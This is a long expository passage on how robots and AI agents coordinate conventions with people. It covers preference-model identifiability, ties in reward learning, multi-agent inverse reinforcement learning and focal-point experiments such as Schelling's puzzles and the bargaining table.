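
### Drafting a plan for both sides

Longer tasks need a division of labour as well as a choice of side. In *Efficient Human-AI Coordination via Preparatory Language-Based Convention* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model drafts a plan for a person and an AI before they cook together in Overcooked. The model receives the person's stated preference, such as delivering soup instead of fetching onions, along with the kitchen's layout and the cooking times. It then lists steps for each cook, such as taking an onion from one place to a particular pot. The person reviews the plan and can send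 it back with comments. The AI carries out its part using two skills it has already learned, fetching and delivering.

The review matters because the drafts are often wrong. When the person wanted ingredients put only in the first pot, a model that worked through the whole problem in one conversation never produced a correct plan. Splitting the problem into five parts, each with its own conversation, raised the success rate to 90%.

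Guan and colleagues tested the method with 12 volunteers, who played three rounds in each of five kitchens. In the first round it scored highest in only one kitchen and tied for first in another. By the third round it beat the best rival in all five, by 4% to 10%. (The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 15%.) Only this method let the volunteers talk to the AI before each round, and the scores don't count that time, so the benefit may come partly from extra planning. Some of the same researchers have since returned to inference. In *Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the agent works out a partner's intention from language and past behaviour.

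### Objections, and the option to refuse

The case for proposing any convention depends on people being indifferent between the options, and they may not be. Hu and Sadigh themselves start from the premise that people often prefer particular equilibria that the reward function scores equally. In the divided building, a robot that says "I'll keep right" settles the residents' disagreement in favour of one half, perhaps without having detected that they disagree.

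Messages also take attention, and Lerer and Peysakhovich want the AI to adapt so that people don't have to. If the robot knows that a person will keep right with probability 0.8, an announcement can raise the chance of passing by at most 0.2. The announcement is worthwhile only if the burden of listening is less than a fifth of the value of a pass. With no local custom, the limit rises to half. A robot that makes the same announcement to everyone in a building where people already keep right would mostly be a nuisance. However, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that people paired with AI built shared conventions less successfully than people paired with each other, which is a reason not to rely on silent adaptation where no custom exists.

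The third objection concerns power. Charness notes that when two parties prefer different conventions, the outcome depends on which of them may send the message. Suppose the robot is carrying a parcel to its owner's door and says that it will take the wall that both parties want. The message is still self-committing and self-signalling, so the person should believe it and give way. The owner then gets 2 and the person gets 1. The message contains nothing false, yet the owner would gain this advantage whenever the robot spoke first. If both sides instead argue for the convention they prefer, they can waste much of what they stood to gain. Farrell and Rabin concede that a rigid social convention may then work better than talk.

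Supporters of proposals can answer much of this by letting people refuse them. The robot could say, "I'll keep right unless you'd rather I kept left." An indifferent person can accept without thinking about it. A resident who prefers the left gains 0.5 by objecting, and will object if the trouble of doing so is less than that gain. The robot must then give way at once, since insisting would restart the shuffle. Guan and colleagues include a similar option by letting people send a plan back.

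Being able to refuse protects people only if they hear the robot's proposal and have time to answer it. Proposing a convention therefore suits a kitchen before work starts better than two vehicles meeting at speed. The robot also keeps some influence, because people who find objecting too much trouble will go along with whatever it suggests. A resident can change which side the robot takes in one encounter, but a rule for the whole building also affects neighbours who would have answered differently.

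## Can feedback tell indifference from disagreement?

Before a robot adopts one side for a whole building, its designer needs to know whether the residents are indifferent or divided. Pooled answers to questions that compare two outcomes at a time cannot distinguish these cases, but answers to other questions can.

Suppose the robot can pass on the left close to the wall (L1) or with a wide gap (L2), and on the right in the same two ways (R1 and R2). In one building, every resident is indifferent among all four outcomes. In the other, half the residents strictly favour the left and half the right, but nobody cares about the gap. The designer shows each resident one pair of outcomes and asks which is better, without offering a tie, so residents with no preference pick at random.

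All six pairs split 50/50 in both the indifferent building and the divided building. In the divided building, L1 against L2 splits evenly because everyone is guessing, and L1 against R1 does so because the two camps cancel out. Asking more residents would only confirm the same six percentages.

Full rankings distinguish the indifferent building from the divided one. In the indifferent building, every order is equally likely, and only one of the other three outcomes is on the same side as the first, so the top two share a side one time in three. In the divided building, the top two always share a side, so a single ranking with L1 first and R2 second would rule that building out. Five rankings in a row whose top two share a side would have only a 1 in 243 chance of occurring in the indifferent building.

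Two easier tasks can also distinguish indifference from disagreement. If residents pick the best of L1, L2 and R1, a third of the indifferent residents pick R1, compared with half of the divided residents. If each resident compares L1 with R1 and then L2 with R2, half of the indifferent residents choose the same side both times, while all of the divided residents do.

People rarely answer this firmly. In the divided building described earlier, a resident valued one convention at 1 and the other at 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such a resident picks their favourite only 62% of the time. The table shows what the designer would then see, and its last column gives roughly how many residents must take part for an 80% chance of detecting the division at the 5% significance level.

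| Task for each resident | What to count | Indifferent | Divided, firm answers | Divided, noisy answers | Residents needed if noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare one left and one right variant | Left chosen | 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| Pick the best of L1, L2 and R1 | R1 chosen | 33.3% | 50% | 34.2% | 22,000 |
| Compare L1 with R1, then L2 with R2 | Same side twice | 50% | 100% | 53.0% | 2,200 |
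| Rank all four | Top two share a side | 33.3% | 100% | 36.9% | 1,400 |

Asking each person more questions greatly reduces the total number of answers needed. With ten left-right comparisons per resident, about 60 residents are enough, because the number of times each resident picks left varies more from person to person in a divided building than in an indifferent one. That is about 600 answers, compared with 4,400 when 2,200 residents answer two questions each.

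This calculation treats each answer as independent of earlier ones. An indifferent resident who remembers saying "left" and repeats it to be consistent will look like someone who prefers the left. The designer can check for this by also asking people to compare L1 with L2 more than once. Nobody cares about that difference, so any consistency in those answers comes from memory or habit.

### Recovering the separate reward functions

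Recovering each camp's reward function and size is harder than detecting that camps exist. A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of answers, so that enough data would determine the true values.

Pairwise comparisons are sometimes enough to tell indifference from disagreement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models over at least five items is generically identifiable, meaning that recovery fails with probability zero if the model parameters are drawn at random.

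Equally good conventions are among those exceptions. If half the residents score the outcomes in one way and the other half give each outcome the opposite score, every pair splits 50/50, however strongly they feel. Uneven splits are ambiguous too. If 60% of residents firmly favour the left and 40% the right, each left-right pair splits 60/40, but a building where everyone mildly prefers the left, by 0.41 points, would produce the same split. Adding more variants of each side changes nothing, because people are indifferent among them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between two scores.

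Even rankings of three items can fail to show which preferences occur together. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, give an example with four items. In one population, half the people rank them a, b, c, d and the other half b, a, d, c. In a second population, half rank them b, a, c, d and half a, b, d, c. People who put a above b also put c above d in the first population, but they put d above c in the second. Any three items include both a and b or both c and d, but never all four, so each ranking of those three is equally common in both populations.

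For full rankings, the main results come from Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*. They studied the Plackett-Luce mixture that Myers and colleagues later used for robots, with M reward functions and rankings of K items. For K of at least 6, they proved that the mixture is generically identifiable if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. The bound is 2 reward functions for rankings of six or seven items, 6 for eight or nine, and 24 for ten. It doesn't apply to the corridor's four outcomes, but a separate theorem shows that two reward functions are identifiable from full rankings of four or more items.

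They also proved that the mixture is not identifiable if K is at most 2M − 1. For two reward functions, three items are therefore too few. Their proof makes all the items but one equally good, so the only information in a ranking is the position of the remaining item. The same construction works in a corridor where the robot can pass on the left, pass on the right, or stop, if every resident is indifferent between left and right but residents differ in how likely they are to rank stopping first.

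| | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Stopping first | Stopping second | Stopping last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Building A** | 70% of residents, who rank stopping first 40% of the time | 30%, who do so 80% of the time | 52% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| **Building B** | 80% of residents, who rank stopping first 60% of the time | 20%, who do so 20% of the time | 52% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

The camps in the two buildings are quite different, but with one ranking per person the buildings produce exactly the same data. Zhao and colleagues point out the same weakness in an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which divided voters into four blocs using rankings of five candidates. Identifying four reward functions requires rankings of at least eight items, so a different set of blocs might have fitted the votes equally well.

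People don't always have to rank every item. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that two reward functions over at least four items can be identified from everyone's ranked top three, or from ranked top twos combined with pairwise comparisons. Choices of a single favourite also work if the designer collects them from sets of two, three and four items. Pairwise comparisons and three-way rankings alone do not guarantee that the reward functions can be recovered.

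### Preferences that vary together

A designer may not want to assume a fixed number of camps. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a probit model, in which each person's rewards for all the items come from one multivariate normal distribution with means μ and a covariance matrix Σ that records how the rewards vary together. In the divided building, people who value L1 highly also value L2 highly and R1 less, so the rewards for L1 and L2 are positively correlated.

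Pairwise comparisons cannot recover Σ. If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the correlations are, and for any other means there are still infinitely many models that fit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices are enough to recover both μ and Σ, apart from a common shift and scale that never affect a choice. Part of the proof obtains the probability of a full ranking from simpler choices:

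P(i above j above k) = P(j beats k) − P(j is the best of the three).

When j beats k, either j is the best of the three or i is above it. Subtracting the first case leaves the second.

They illustrate what the correlations add with an old puzzle about buses. Half of a population prefers red buses to blue ones, and people are evenly split between two makers of red bus. When both makers' red buses are offered alongside a blue one, a model with independent rewards predicts that two thirds of people will choose red, although only half prefer it. The best-of-three question in the corridor has the same structure, with L1 and L2 as the red buses. The model with correlated rewards can capture that preferences for L1 and L2 go together, but it cannot represent two separate camps because a normal distribution has only one peak.

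Absolute ratings are another source of information. Fang and colleagues consider a model that gives each response a mean reward and a standard deviation. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every pairwise probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the amount of spread. They prove that ratings against two quality thresholds can. For example, let the threshold for "acceptable" be 0 and the threshold for "excellent" be 1. If 84% of residents rate "both left" as at least acceptable and 16% rate it as excellent, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is about 1.

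A wide spread in ratings could come from disagreement, or from people using the words "acceptable" and "excellent" differently. Fang and colleagues took the ratings in their experiments from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the results support the statistical method more than they show how well human ratings would work.

### Letting people call a tie

The designer could also let residents say that two outcomes are equally good. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compare two classic ways to add this answer to the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967. They assumed that a judge notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold α. Setting ν = exp α, their model gives

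P(A over B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + ν exp r(B)]

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) exp r(A) exp r(B) / {[exp r(A) + ν exp r(B)] [exp r(B) + ν exp r(A)]}.

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement. When people do choose, the odds of A over B should be exp r(A) to exp r(B), just as without ties, and Rao and Kupper's model doesn't satisfy this. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of the two wins. With D = exp r(A) + exp r(B) + 2ν exp{[r(A) + r(B)]/2}, the result is

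P(A over B) = exp r(A) / D

P(tie) = 2ν exp{[r(A) + r(B)]/2} / D.

In both models, ν controls how readily people call a tie, and ties become less common as the gap between the scores grows. For two equally good outcomes, the probability of a tie is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) in Rao and Kupper's model and ν/(1 + ν) in Davidson's. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, so both probabilities are ½.

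With the tie option, one question per resident is enough to tell the two buildings apart. Indifferent residents call L1 and R1 a tie half the time, while divided residents with firm preferences never do, though their answers still split evenly between the two. Rao and Kupper's model predicts ties in 11% of answers when the preference gap is 3 points and 47.7% when it is only 0.5. At the smaller gap, the designer would need about 3,800 answers to detect the difference from 50%.

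A low tie rate could also mean that residents dislike calling any pair a tie. Comparing L1 with L2 also helps to test this, because everyone in both buildings is indifferent between them. If residents call that pair a tie half the time but call L1 and R1 a tie only 11% of the time, they disagree about the side. A single reward function cannot fit both results, since equal scores for L1, L2 and R1 would imply equal tie rates.

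Forcing people to choose can also distort the learned rewards. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculated that if people pick at random when they would have called a tie, a Bradley-Terry model underestimates every nonzero reward gap. With ν = 3, it learns a true gap of 1 as 0.77. The model still rates two equal conventions equally, but it underestimates how much better passing is than colliding. Liu and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning with a tie model, although language models rather than people labelled the ties in their data.

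Developers often discard ties. Chen and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2, whose developers used pairs with a clear winner for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping ties on translation and summarisation tasks. Including ties worsened the results of ordinary DPO, which treats one response in each tied pair as the winner. The versions of DPO based on the two tie models avoided this decline and stayed closer to the reference policy, as the earlier formula for exact ties would predict.

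These tied pairs were responses with similar automatic scores. Such scores cannot show whether people would be indifferent between two translations or disagree about which is better, so labeling ties this way may train the model to treat disagreement as indifference.

### Using several answers from one person

Repeated questions help because they connect a person's answers to one another. Oh and Shah record each answer as +1 or −1. If a share α_m of people have reward function m, and P_mk is the average answer those people give to question k, then

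average answer to question k = Σ_m α_m P_mk

average product of one person's answers to questions k and l = Σ_m α_m P_mk P_ml.

In the noisy divided building, residents who prefer the left average 0.24 on each left-right question, and the others average −0.24. The average over everyone is 0, as in the indifferent building. But the product of two answers from the same person averages 0 in the indifferent building and 0.06 in the divided one, because the average product is positive for both groups.

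Oh and Shah use such averages, along with products of three answers, to work out how each group answers each question, and then recover each group's reward function from those answers. They prove that for large collections of items, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of items and groups if the groups differ enough.

All of this requires a dataset that records which answers came from the same person. A developer who deletes even anonymous identifiers loses that information permanently. In Kalra and colleagues' simulated kitchen, robots did far better when the method had it.

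### Testing reward models on equally good answers

A reward model can also fail to give equal scores when it should. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests for this with 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A model's result is a weighted combination of two measures. The first is whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one. The second is whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. A model that gave "red" 8, "green" 4 and a wrong answer 3 would pass the first and fail the second.

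The leading models in the 2025 paper scored from 67.2 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 90.6 (a version of LMUnit, a model built for evaluating text) on this test. Skywork-Reward-V2, which had the best average over the whole benchmark, scored 81.2. Training data made a large difference. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same small Qwen model, the best models scored 62.4 with one collection of comparisons, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both.

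A model could get a perfect score on this test and still have arbitrary preferences. If it scores correct answers above incorrect ones by a margin of 1, it passes the second measure even with gaps of up to 1 between correct answers. A much smaller gap can offset a 9 to 1 habit in the reference policy, as the corridor advice example showed. The test also includes no groups of people who disagree. It measures whether a model gives similar scores to equally correct answers, but a model that averaged away a real disagreement would also give similar scores.

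### What behaviour reveals about preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from people's behaviour instead of asking them about their preferences, but it has to assume that they act well according to that function. When several people interact, each person's best action depends on what the others do, so researchers usually assume that they are playing an equilibrium.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the feasible reward set as all the reward functions that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. Suppose two residents always keep left, and write R(own side, other's side) for a resident's reward. The only condition for each of them is

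R(left, left) ≥ R(right, left).

In other words, neither would gain by switching alone. Nothing restricts R(right, right), because nobody sees both residents keep right. All of these rewards are therefore feasible:

| What residents think | Both left | Both right | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides are equally good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left is better | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right would be better if everyone switched | 1 | 2 | 0 |
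| Passing on the right is worse than a clash | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Keeping left shows that "both left" is an equilibrium, which is true in every row, but it doesn't show that residents prefer the left. In the last row, keeping left is best whatever the other person does, so there is no second convention. Freihaut and Ramponi warn about this kind of mistaken inference in particular, because a robot that learned the wrong reward would misjudge what people would do elsewhere.

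They suggest requiring the reward to be consistent with every equilibrium of the true game, though finding even one equilibrium can take too much computation in large games. In the corridor, this would mean also watching a building where everyone keeps right, which adds the condition R(right, right) ≥ R(left, right). That eliminates the last row but leaves the other three, because equilibrium conditions only relate outcomes that differ in one person's action, and "both left" and "both right" differ in two.

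### Does randomness leave only one equilibrium?

Freihaut and Ramponi's main proposal is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to each person's reward. People then make mistakes, but costly mistakes are less common. If the other person keeps left with probability q, a resident's probability p of keeping left satisfies

p = sigmoid(b × [expected reward of left − expected reward of right]),

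where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and b is larger when people respond more reliably to rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi state that such games have a unique equilibrium, citing work by Leonardos and colleagues from 2021. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same claim.

The corridor is a counterexample. Keeping left has an expected reward of q and keeping right 1 − q, so p = sigmoid(b(2q − 1)), and the same equation holds with the roles reversed. The sigmoid is an increasing function, which forces p and q to be equal. Any equilibrium must therefore satisfy

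p = sigmoid(b(2p − 1)).

One solution is always p = ½, where the right-hand side has slope b/2. If b is at most 2, the curve never crosses the line again. If b is greater than 2, the curve is steeper than the line at ½ but must flatten out before reaching 0 or 1, so it crosses the line twice more.

| b | Probabilities of keeping left in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 14%, 50%, 86% |
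| 3 | 7%, 50%, 93% |
| 4 | 2%, 50%, 98% |

Randomness therefore leaves a single equilibrium only when people are quite unreliable. At b = 2, someone certain that the other person will keep left still goes right 12% of the time. If people make fewer mistakes than that, the left-hand and right-hand conventions are both equilibria, and a robot that knew only the reward and b, even exactly, could not determine which one a building follows.

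### Habit mistaken for preference

The equation for p still constrains the rewards, because it holds at every equilibrium. If b is 3 and residents keep left 93% of the time, the equation implies that the expected reward of keeping left exceeds that of keeping right by 0.86. A robot that treats each resident as choosing a side without regard to the others will attribute the whole 0.86 to a preference for the left. If it then moves to a building where 93% of people keep right, this supposed preference exactly cancels the advantage of matching them, so the robot has no reason to keep right.

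A robot that allows for the other person's behaviour avoids this mistake, but it still cannot determine the rewards. The 0.86 is an average over what the other person may do:

0.93 × [R(left, left) − R(right, left)] − 0.07 × [R(right, right) − R(left, right)] = 0.86.

If clashes are worth 0, this holds when each convention is worth 1. It also holds when "both left" is worth 1.08 and "both right" is worth 2. People who would much rather everyone switched to the right would keep left as often as people who are indifferent.

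Freihaut and Ramponi show that the rewards become identifiable, up to a constant, in zero-sum games where each reward is the sum of one term for each person's action. This doesn't help in the corridor, because with rewards of that form, the best side for one person would not depend on the other's side, so there would be nothing to coordinate.

Seeing the same people under both conventions helps more. Suppose residents who keep left 93% of the time at home work in an office where people keep right, and keep left only 7% of the time there. The office gives a second equation, with 0.93 and 0.07 swapped and −0.86 on the right-hand side. The only solution to both equations is that matching the other person is worth 1 more than clashing on either side. If both kinds of clash are equally bad, the residents are indifferent between the conventions.

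Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a related result for people who care about one another's rewards as well as their own. Observing each person in two groups whose members behave differently enough can identify everyone's own rewards up to a constant, even if the designer doesn't know how much each person cares about others. A robot that watches only one building never observes its residents in a second group, so its designer would have to ask them to compare "both left" with "both right", and let them say that they don't mind.

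## Do people choose the same option without talking?

Two residents who don't mind which side they pass on still seldom collide in their corridor. If a robot could choose the way they do, it could pass someone for the first time without announcing a side or watching for that person's habits. Economists have studied how people make the same choice in a single encounter without talking, mostly with small laboratory games in which two strangers earn money if their choices match. Repeated encounters are a different problem because people can learn from earlier ones.

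### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. In a game with two players and two actions each, one equilibrium risk-dominates another if the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger.

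The two criteria can conflict. In Aumann's stag hunt, two hunters earn 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits, so hunting the stag payoff-dominates. If both are hunting the stag, a hunter who switches to rabbits alone earns 8 instead of 9, so the product of their losses is 1. If both are hunting rabbits, a hunter who switches to the stag alone earns 0 instead of 7, so the product is 49, and hunting rabbits risk-dominates. A hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the other will do so is above ⅞.

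In the corridor, each convention is worth 1 to both parties, and each party would lose 1 by leaving it, so neither criterion favours a side. The criteria don't select between the opposed partners' equilibria either, because in both, one party would lose 2 by deviating and the other would lose 1, giving a product of 2. A theory based only on payoffs can't distinguish between such equilibria.

Even when payoff dominance applies, it may not settle the choice. In *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) review a study by Bett and colleagues in which two players had to agree, without talking, on a split of 7 and 6 or a split of 6 and 6. The first split gave one player more and the other the same amount, yet only 60% of players in each role chose it. At that rate, two players would match 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. The rest may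 have chosen 6 and 6 because it was equal. So if a robot's owner slightly prefers one wall, the robot can't assume that an indifferent person will expect it to take that wall.

### Schelling's questions and the coordination index

Schelling gave people he knew a series of coordination puzzles, without paying them. When he asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they couldn't communicate, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Many of them lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central. When he asked them to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, 36 of 42 said heads.

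Later researchers measure this kind of agreement with a coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If m_j of the N people chose option j, the index is

c = Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

For Schelling's coin question, c = (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 0.75. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply c by the number of options, A. This normalised index, c*, is about 1 when people choose at random and A when everyone agrees. For the coin question, c* is 1.5 out of a possible 2. A robot that always said heads would match a randomly chosen respondent 86% of the time, compared with about 75% for two randomly chosen respondents.

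### Salience, level-k reasoning and team reasoning

It is hard to explain why a rational person should say heads, because heads is the right answer only if the partner also says heads, and the partner faces the same question. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished three ways in which an option can stand out. An option has primary salience for a person if they would pick it when nothing depends on the choice, perhaps because they like it or because it comes to mind first. It has secondary salience if they expect it to have primary salience for other people. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that would lead people to the same choice if they all used it.

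Level-k reasoning builds on primary and secondary salience. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the partner, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. (In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels.) When both players only want to match, the higher levels all choose the same option. Someone who thinks most people would pick Paris says Paris, and so does someone who expects that reply. The theory predicts that people trying to match will choose the option they would guess others pick.

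Team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, gives players a reason to act on Schelling salience. Each player asks what the two of them should do, rather than what to do given the partner's likely choice. Each looks for the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it, then does their own part.

The two theories can lead to different choices. Suppose two people each see three blue squares and one red one and have to choose the same square. Nine in ten people with nothing at stake would pick a blue square, spread evenly over the three. A level-1 player expects 30% of people to pick each blue square and 10% to pick the red one, and so chooses a blue square. A team reasoner compares rules that both people could follow. The pair would match one time in three with "choose a blue square" and every time with "choose the red square", so the team reasoner chooses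 red.

Critics of team reasoning see it as an unnecessary departure from the usual theory of individual choice. A person needs some reason to think that their partner reasons the same way. In this example a slight reason is enough, because red is the better choice for anyone who thinks that more than one in six partners is a team reasoner. Someone who wants to match but thinks the share is lower should choose blue, no matter how good the rule about red would be for the pair.

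### Picking, guessing and matching

Mehta and colleagues tested whether people who want to match do more than name their own favourites. One group of students answered open questions however they liked. Another group answered the same questions but was paid for matching an unknown partner. When asked for a day of the year, about 6% of the first group named 25 December, compared with 44% of the second.

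For some questions, the most popular answer also changed. When asked for a number, people with no incentive most often wrote 7 (11%), while those trying to match most often wrote 1 (40%). For colours, the most common answer was blue (39%) in the first group and red (59%) in the second. A robot that had learned people's favourite colours perfectly would therefore have named blue in the matching game and usually failed. What people choose for themselves can be a poor guide to what they choose when they have to coordinate, even when the question is the same.

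These shifts suggest that people look for rules, such as taking the first whole number. But people who answered "red" may also have believed, wrongly, that most others would pick red. To separate these explanations, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, asked some participants to pick an option freely, some to guess what another person had picked, and some to try to match a partner. Level-k reasoning predicts that the matching answers will resemble the guesses, while team reasoning predicts that matching answers will move towards the option easiest to single out.

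In Amsterdam, one set of options was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, of which only Mannheim isn't a capital. Mannheim got 17% of guesses, but 44% of people trying to match chose it, as team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham, a similar set was Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Paris got 51% of guesses and 61% of matching attempts, as level-k reasoning predicts, and few people used the odd-one-out rule, which would have led them to Calais.

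Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people adapt their reasoning to the situation. The contrast can't show that Dutch and English people reason differently in general, because the cities weren't the same. Following secondary salience worked fairly well in Nottingham because half of all guesses were already on Paris. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) later tested another simple explanation, that each player assumes the partner chooses at random and makes the best reply to that, but their results didn't fit it.

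### When famous options get in the way

In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) are more skeptical of people's ability to coordinate without talking. They object that Bardsley and colleagues never tested how many people would have chosen Mannheim from a set of equally obscure towns. In their experiment, students in San Diego read the names of two American presidents and one Chinese city on cards, and earned $5 if they chose the same name as an anonymous partner. Each student shuffled the cards before reading them, so nobody could rely on the order of the names.

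Some sets used famous names and others used obscure ones. Separate groups either guessed what others had picked or earned money for identifying the option that differed from the rest. The table shows how often people chose the city.

| Options | Guessing | Trying to match | Identifying the different one | Chance that two people match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% | 47% |
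| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% | 33% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% | 34% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 76% | 74% | 94% | 58% |

Most people used the city to coordinate when the options were two obscure presidents and Tianjin, but they did no better than chance when the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai. Nearly everyone could pick out Shanghai when Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked them to look for the option that differed, so the players had the information they needed but didn't use it.

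A second experiment with photographs of three women and one man gave the same pattern. When none of the four was famous, 57% of people trying to match chose the man. When all four were celebrities, 35% did. He was chosen by 25% when only the women were famous and by 90% when only he was.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich infer that famous options draw people away from team reasoning and towards thinking about what others will find salient. Level-k reasoning doesn't fit all the results, though. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, about half the guesses named Shanghai, but players chose it only 38% of the time. Players who simply acted on such guesses should have chosen it more often, although the two groups were small enough that the gap could be due to chance.

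Both theories are sometimes right, so a robot that followed only one would sometimes fail to match people. A robot programmed to choose the odd one out would match 64% of people in the first row of the table and 22% in the third. One programmed to choose what people most often guess would do well with Shanghai and the obscure presidents, but in Amsterdam it would not have chosen Mannheim. It would be safer to base the robot's choices on observations of people trying to match on similar options than on either rule.

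### A ten-cent difference

These games were designed to make players indifferent between the options by paying the same for every match. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) studied what happens when each player gains slightly more from a different option.

In the main paid game, two anonymous members of a class each circled X or Y. The instructions, which appear in the paper's web appendix, stressed that matching was in both players' interest. When matching on either letter paid each player $5, 76% chose X, so a random pair would match 64% of the time. In the other versions, matching on X paid one player $5 and the other more, and matching on Y reversed the payments.

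| Larger payment | Chose X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (equal payments) | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to bring the match rate below the 50% that coin tosses would give. When the larger payoff was $5.10, players tended to choose the option that paid their partner more. About 78% of the players whom X paid less chose it, compared with 28% of those it paid more. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more, so they again often failed to match.

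Level-k reasoning can explain this reversal if level-0 players respond to the payments instead of the label. Suppose a level-0 player chooses their own better-paid option 52% of the time. In the $5.10 game, a level-1 player can expect $2.60 from giving way (a 0.52 chance of $5) and $2.45 from insisting (a 0.48 chance of $5.10), so they give way. In the $6 game, insisting is worth $2.88, so the same player insists. If most people on both sides reason at level 1, they mismatch in both games.

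Team reasoning explains these results less well. Two players who asked what would be best for the pair should still have chosen X, since X and Y pay the same in total and X stands out. Many players evidently stopped reasoning this way once their interests differed.

Schelling had expected people to coordinate on focal points despite such conflicts. In one of his questions, matching on heads gave player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails reversed the amounts. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position and 15 of 22 in B's chose heads, so a randomly paired A and B would have matched 58% of the time. His respondents were few and only imagined the money, so Crawford and colleagues' paid game is the better evidence.

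People might try harder if more money were at stake. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with payments a tenth as large and three times as large. Higher stakes made people more likely to match on the salient label when payments were equal, but made no difference when payments were unequal.

The corridor robot therefore can't treat near-indifference as indifference. A learned reward model might score "both left" at 1.00 and "both right" at 0.98 for one party and the reverse for the other, and a designer would reasonably round both to a tie. In Crawford and colleagues' game, players didn't ignore a 2% difference in payment. However, their instructions showed both players' payments beside each option, whereas two people in a corridor can't see each other's payoffs.

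### When focal points survive a conflict

Isoni and colleagues suspected that the X and Y game made the conflict unusually hard to set aside. In 2013 they reported a different design, the bargaining table, that looks more like a dispute over real things. Two players see a grid with a home base for each player and two discs worth money. Each player secretly claims one or both discs. Players keep what they claimed unless both claimed the same disc, in which case neither gets anything.

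In some versions, one disc lay near each player's base, which suggested that each should take the nearer one. In others, the discs' positions did not suggest who should take which disc. The table shows the average share of the available money that players earned.

| Values of the two discs | Claimed the nearer disc (left player, right player) | Money earned, with a nearer disc | Money earned, without one |
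|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 76%, 78% | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 66%, 62% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 66%, 52% | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Distance from the bases affected choices even when the discs had different values, so a modest conflict doesn't always eliminate a focal point. But the benefit fell from 38 percentage points when the discs had equal values to 16 when the values were 6 and 5. With values of 10 and 1, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

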